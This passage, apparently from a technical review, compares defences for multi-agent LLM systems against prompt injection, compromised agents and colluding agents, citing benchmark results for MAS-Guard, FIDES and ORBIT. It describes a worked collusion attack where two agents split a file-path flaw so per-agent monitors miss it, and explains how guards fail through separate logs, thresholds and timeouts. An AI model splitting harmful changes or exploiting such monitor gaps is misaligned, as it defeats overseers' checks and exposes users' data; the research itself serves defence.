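The two layers differed in what they were built to check as well as where they sat, so the experiment does not show that the best place for a guard in a multi-agent system is between agents.

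For OverThink, the charter had no restrictions on topics or capabilities, and the Control Plane didn't enforce charters, so the outer layer could not have stopped those attacks from any position. For AgentLeak, the charters listed the fields that each scenario allowed and prohibited, but the inner layer had no check for private data. In one case, an assistant sent a reviewer an ordinary draft letter that contained a social security number. A-Guard let it through, but the charter check blocked it. An inner check with the same list of fields might have blocked it too.

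The two layers' positions also overlap. In TAMAS and Agent Security Bench, the outer layer covered both messages between agents and the boundary between agents and their tools. A fully opaque agent would hide its tool calls, so the "between agents only" column may overstate how much protection is available for such an agent.

A test that isolates the effect of position would have to put the same detector in each place. *ChannelGuard* (2026), a defence for multi-agent systems, comes close. It checks text against the same fixed list of phrases at six placements, including the user's query, the subtasks, the tool results and the memory reads. It credits each stopped attack to the first layer that blocked it. This shows where attacks are stopped, but not which layers are redundant, because later layers never receive the attacks that earlier ones block. Turning off one layer at a time, as Kachuee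 and colleagues did, is a better way to find redundant layers.

Their other combinations show that most of the outer layer's benefit came from the model's judgment of content. The checks in ordinary code alone reduced the overall rate only from 27.1% to 26.4%. Many of the attacks used permitted routes and valid formats, so those checks had nothing to reject. They are still useful for rules that must always hold. In one ACIArena run, for example, they blocked a message because it contained a prohibited web address.

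MAS-Guard also cut the overall attack success rate for agents that ran on other models, from 30.6% to 4.2% with Muse Glimmer 30B and from 30.9% to 8.8% with Grok 4.3. With Grok 4.3, 26.6% of attacks on ACIArena and 17.0% of those on AgentLeak still succeeded.

### The comparison with FIDES

Kachuee and colleagues also tested their own integration of FIDES, the Microsoft system that keeps untrusted text out of the planner's prompt. The table compares it with MAS-Guard, again using GPT-5.6 Terra. "Ordinary tasks" is the benchmarks' score on tasks without an attack.

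| Benchmark | Attack success: MAS-Guard | Attack success: FIDES | Ordinary tasks: MAS-Guard | Ordinary tasks: FIDES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACIArena | 11.0% | 1.2% | 81.8% | 75.8% |
| AgentLeak | 5.0% | 0.0% | 22.2% | 18.6% |
| OmniLeak | 0.0% | 0.0% | 61.6% | 63.4% |
| TAMAS | 2.5% | 8.5% | 18.3% | 18.8% |
| Agent Security Bench | 13.2% | 39.3% | 43.5% | 51.1% |
| OverThink | 0.0% | 0.0% | 80.7% | 49.1% |
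| All six | 4.8% | 8.2% | 48.4% | 43.3% |
| The four multi-agent benchmarks (arithmetic) | 5.0% | 1.4% | 41.0% | 40.4% |

Without a guard, the agents scored 50.0% on ordinary tasks. FIDES lowered that score by 6.7 percentage points overall, and MAS-Guard lowered it by 1.6. Nearly all of the drop under FIDES comes from OverThink, where the agent has to answer questions from retrieved documents. The planner can't read those documents under FIDES, and the score on OverThink fell from 81.3% to 49.1%.

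On the four multi-agent benchmarks, FIDES let through fewer attacks than MAS-Guard and scored almost the same on ordinary tasks. The same calculation for the other two models also gives FIDES the lower attack success rate (3.2% against 4.1% with Muse Glimmer 30B, and 4.0% against 13.6% with Grok 4.3). On ordinary tasks, FIDES scored higher than MAS-Guard with Muse Glimmer 30B (48.4% against 45.7%) but lower with Grok 4.3 (44.4% against 53.3%).

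However, FIDES failed to stop an attack in one Agent Security Bench case, where the attacker's instruction arrived at the end of the user's own request and the agent ran the attacker's tool. FIDES presumably treated the instruction as trusted because it came with the user's request. On TAMAS, FIDES also had little effect with GPT-5.6 Terra and Grok 4.3, and the attack success rate with Muse Glimmer 30B rose from 15.2% to 23.9%.

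### Limits of the MAS-Guard results

The results depend on good policies. Kachuee and colleagues used an AI coding agent to write the charters from each benchmark's documentation and from sample cases kept separate from the test cases. These policies were still tailored to the benchmarks. The ACIArena charters, for example, prohibited that benchmark's invented private identity and credentials. A hospital would have to write its policies without such a precise description of the attacks it will face. Kachuee and colleagues acknowledge that an incomplete policy can leave unsafe behaviour unchecked and that an overly strict one can block legitimate work.

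MAS-Guard's threat model excludes attackers who take over the operating system or the framework, or who send messages by a route that MAS-Guard can't intercept. The AgentLeak test covered only the final output, messages, tool inputs and tool outputs, so it gives no evidence about shared memory, logs or artifacts.

The attack success rate doesn't measure how serious an attack is. It also doesn't show whether the agents finished the user's task while under attack, which the study leaves for future work. For example, two defences count as equally successful in a case where an attacker added an instruction to a request for a research summary. MAS-Guard blocked the whole request, so the user got no summary. Spotlighting with delimiters, which marks the input as untrusted data, also prevented the attack, and the agent still completed half of the required steps.

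A completed tool call doesn't prove that the user got what they asked for, either. In an ordinary OmniLeak task, the guard model AgentDoG 1.5 blocked an internal message that contained the requested department names. The notification agent still emailed the recipient to say that the data wasn't available. A test of HospitalGPT should therefore check the text of each reminder, not just whether the SMS tool ran.

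### ORBIT's test of colluding agents

*ORBIT* (Hagag, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) presents an open-source test framework that lets researchers change the attack, the defence or the connections between agents while keeping everything else the same. It extends Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's evaluation software. The scenarios cover web browsing, desktop use, coding, customer service and the allocation of shared resources, and each runs with and without an attack.

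The most informative experiment uses real bugs from open-source software. Several GPT-5.4 agents work on the same code, and each has its own bug to fix. In the compromised-agent attack, one agent has secret instructions to insert a security flaw while it fixes its bug. In the collusion attack, two agents each make a change that looks harmless, and the flaw exists only when the changes come together. For example:

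1. Agent A moves some file-reading code into a new function. It leaves out the check on the file path and adds a comment that the caller performs this check.
2. Agent B calls the new function with a path that a user supplies, without checking it.
3. An outside user can now read files that should be off limits.

Hagag and colleagues tested four defences with 50 runs per attack.

| Defence | Compromised agent succeeds | Colluding pair succeeds | Ordinary tasks completed |
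|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72% | 30% | 55.5% |
| Security instructions in the system prompt | 64% | 40% | 62.5% |
| Monitor that reads one action at a time | 12% | 30% | 52.0% |
| Guardian with the agent's history | 12% | 34% | 57.5% |
| Dual-LLM | 48% | 24% | 46.5% |

The monitor is GPT-5 Nano, a small model that gives each message and tool call a suspicion score between 0 and 1. The system blocks anything that scores at least 0.5. The monitor worked well against a single compromised agent, whose edits often look suspicious on their own, but it blocked almost nothing in the collusion runs. With 50 runs, the 95% confidence interval for its effect on collusion ranges from a 14-point reduction to a 14-point increase, so a small benefit remains possible.

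The guardian's failure is more surprising, because the guardian reads the whole history of the agent it is checking. It fails because it keeps a separate log for each agent. When it checks agent B's call to the new function, it receives B's earlier messages but not A's edit, so no single check covers both halves of the attack.

A guard on the combined code would receive both changes. In a group chat, the manager is best suited to run a similar check, since every message passes through it. Hagag and colleagues didn't test either arrangement. The wording of the guards' prompts may also have contributed, as the criteria the researchers publish for detecting specific attacks cover prompt injection and compromised agents, but not collusion.

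None of the four defences worked against every threat. When a user asked agents to write malware, the system prompt, the monitor and the guardian each cut the success rate from 11.2% to zero. The dual-LLM design, which has a model without tools summarise untrusted text, only lowered it to 8.8%, a change too small to distinguish from chance. This design removes injected instructions from tool results, but in this test the harmful instruction was the user's own request. A deployer who tested only malware requests would have chosen the system prompt, which had no measurable effect on the compromised agent.

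### The cost to ordinary work

The monitor wrongly blocked at least one action in 14 of 50 ordinary coding tasks (28%). The agents usually recovered by trying another approach, and the share of completed work didn't change measurably. However, a compromised agent can also try another approach after a block. False blocks would do more damage in a system where agents can't retry or where an action has to happen at a particular time.

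Raising the blocking threshold to 0.9 reduced false blocks from 27 to 3 but increased the compromised agent's success rate from 12% to 30%.

With the dual-LLM design, the agents had no blocks to recover from, but it was the only defence that measurably reduced the work they completed on the coding tasks. The reduction was 9.2 percentage points (95% confidence interval 4.5 to 14.0). Hagag and colleagues attribute this to the summaries, which leave out details that the agent needs. The loss occurs on every task, whether or not there is an attack.

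A slow monitor can also distort the results. In a test of resource allocation with larger models, the monitor was so slow that the agents got only about 40% of their turns before time ran out. Hagag and colleagues excluded those runs. Including them might have made it look as if the monitor had stopped an attack that had only run out of time. A deployer should therefore record how many turns the agents completed as well as how long each check took.

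Timeouts can have the opposite effect. If MAS-Guard takes longer than the 45 seconds Kachuee and colleagues allowed for each event, it delivers the event unchecked. A system that did well when tested under light load could therefore let attacks through when heavy load slows the guard's model, even if no detector gives a wrong verdict.

The same allocation tests show why attacks should be run without guards first. The colluding agents gained no measurable advantage over the honest ones even without a defence, so the tests couldn't show whether any defence worked. OmniLeak had much the same problem with GPT-5.6 Terra, where the attack score was only 0.1% without guards.

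The deployer also has to test the actual arrangement of agents. On harmful web-browsing tasks, the attack success rate for Qwen3-235B rose from 17% with one agent to 36% when an orchestrator directed several agents. The rate for GPT-5.4 was 3% in both arrangements. Changing the model or the arrangement can therefore invalidate an earlier result even if the guards stay the same.

Many organisations can afford such tests, since 50 coding runs with GPT-5.4 and the small monitor cost about $41 in total. Some results still need checking by hand, because ORBIT uses an LLM to judge most attacks, and that judge disagreed with a human on 9 of 100 cases.

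### What fixed attacks cannot show

A fixed attack uses text that its author wrote without seeing how the defended system responds. If it succeeds, the system has a gap, but if it fails, an attacker who can reword it and try again might still succeed. *ORBIT* used fixed attack templates, and Hagag and colleagues expect that this makes the defences look better than they are. Kachuee and colleagues don't report tests with an attacker who adapts to MAS-Guard, although they warn that attackers could use its feedback to develop stronger attacks.

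Defences can do much worse against attackers who adapt than against fixed attacks. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) tested 12 published defences against attackers who adapted to each one, and the attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. Most of the 12 had originally reported attack success rates near zero. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) found a similar gap for agents running on a small model, Qwen3-4B. Attacks succeeded up to 50% of the time against defences that had done well against fixed attacks, including PIGuard, once the attacker could observe the outcomes and revise the injected text.

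A failed adaptive attack doesn't necessarily show that a defence is robust. *RAISED* (2026), which trains agents to better resist prompt injection, tested its defence with an automated attacker. The attacker couldn't improve because it never received a useful signal about which attempts were better, so the paper doesn't count its failure as evidence of robustness. A deployer can check for this problem by running the same attacker against the unguarded system. If it makes no progress there, the test needs a better attacker.

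Adaptive attacks can also identify a guard that withstands them. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine defence configurations against an attacker that revised its strategy over hundreds of rounds. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. A filter in ordinary application code, which checked each response before it reached the user, leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks. This is strong evidence for filtering the final output, but it doesn't extend to the channels inside a multi-agent system.
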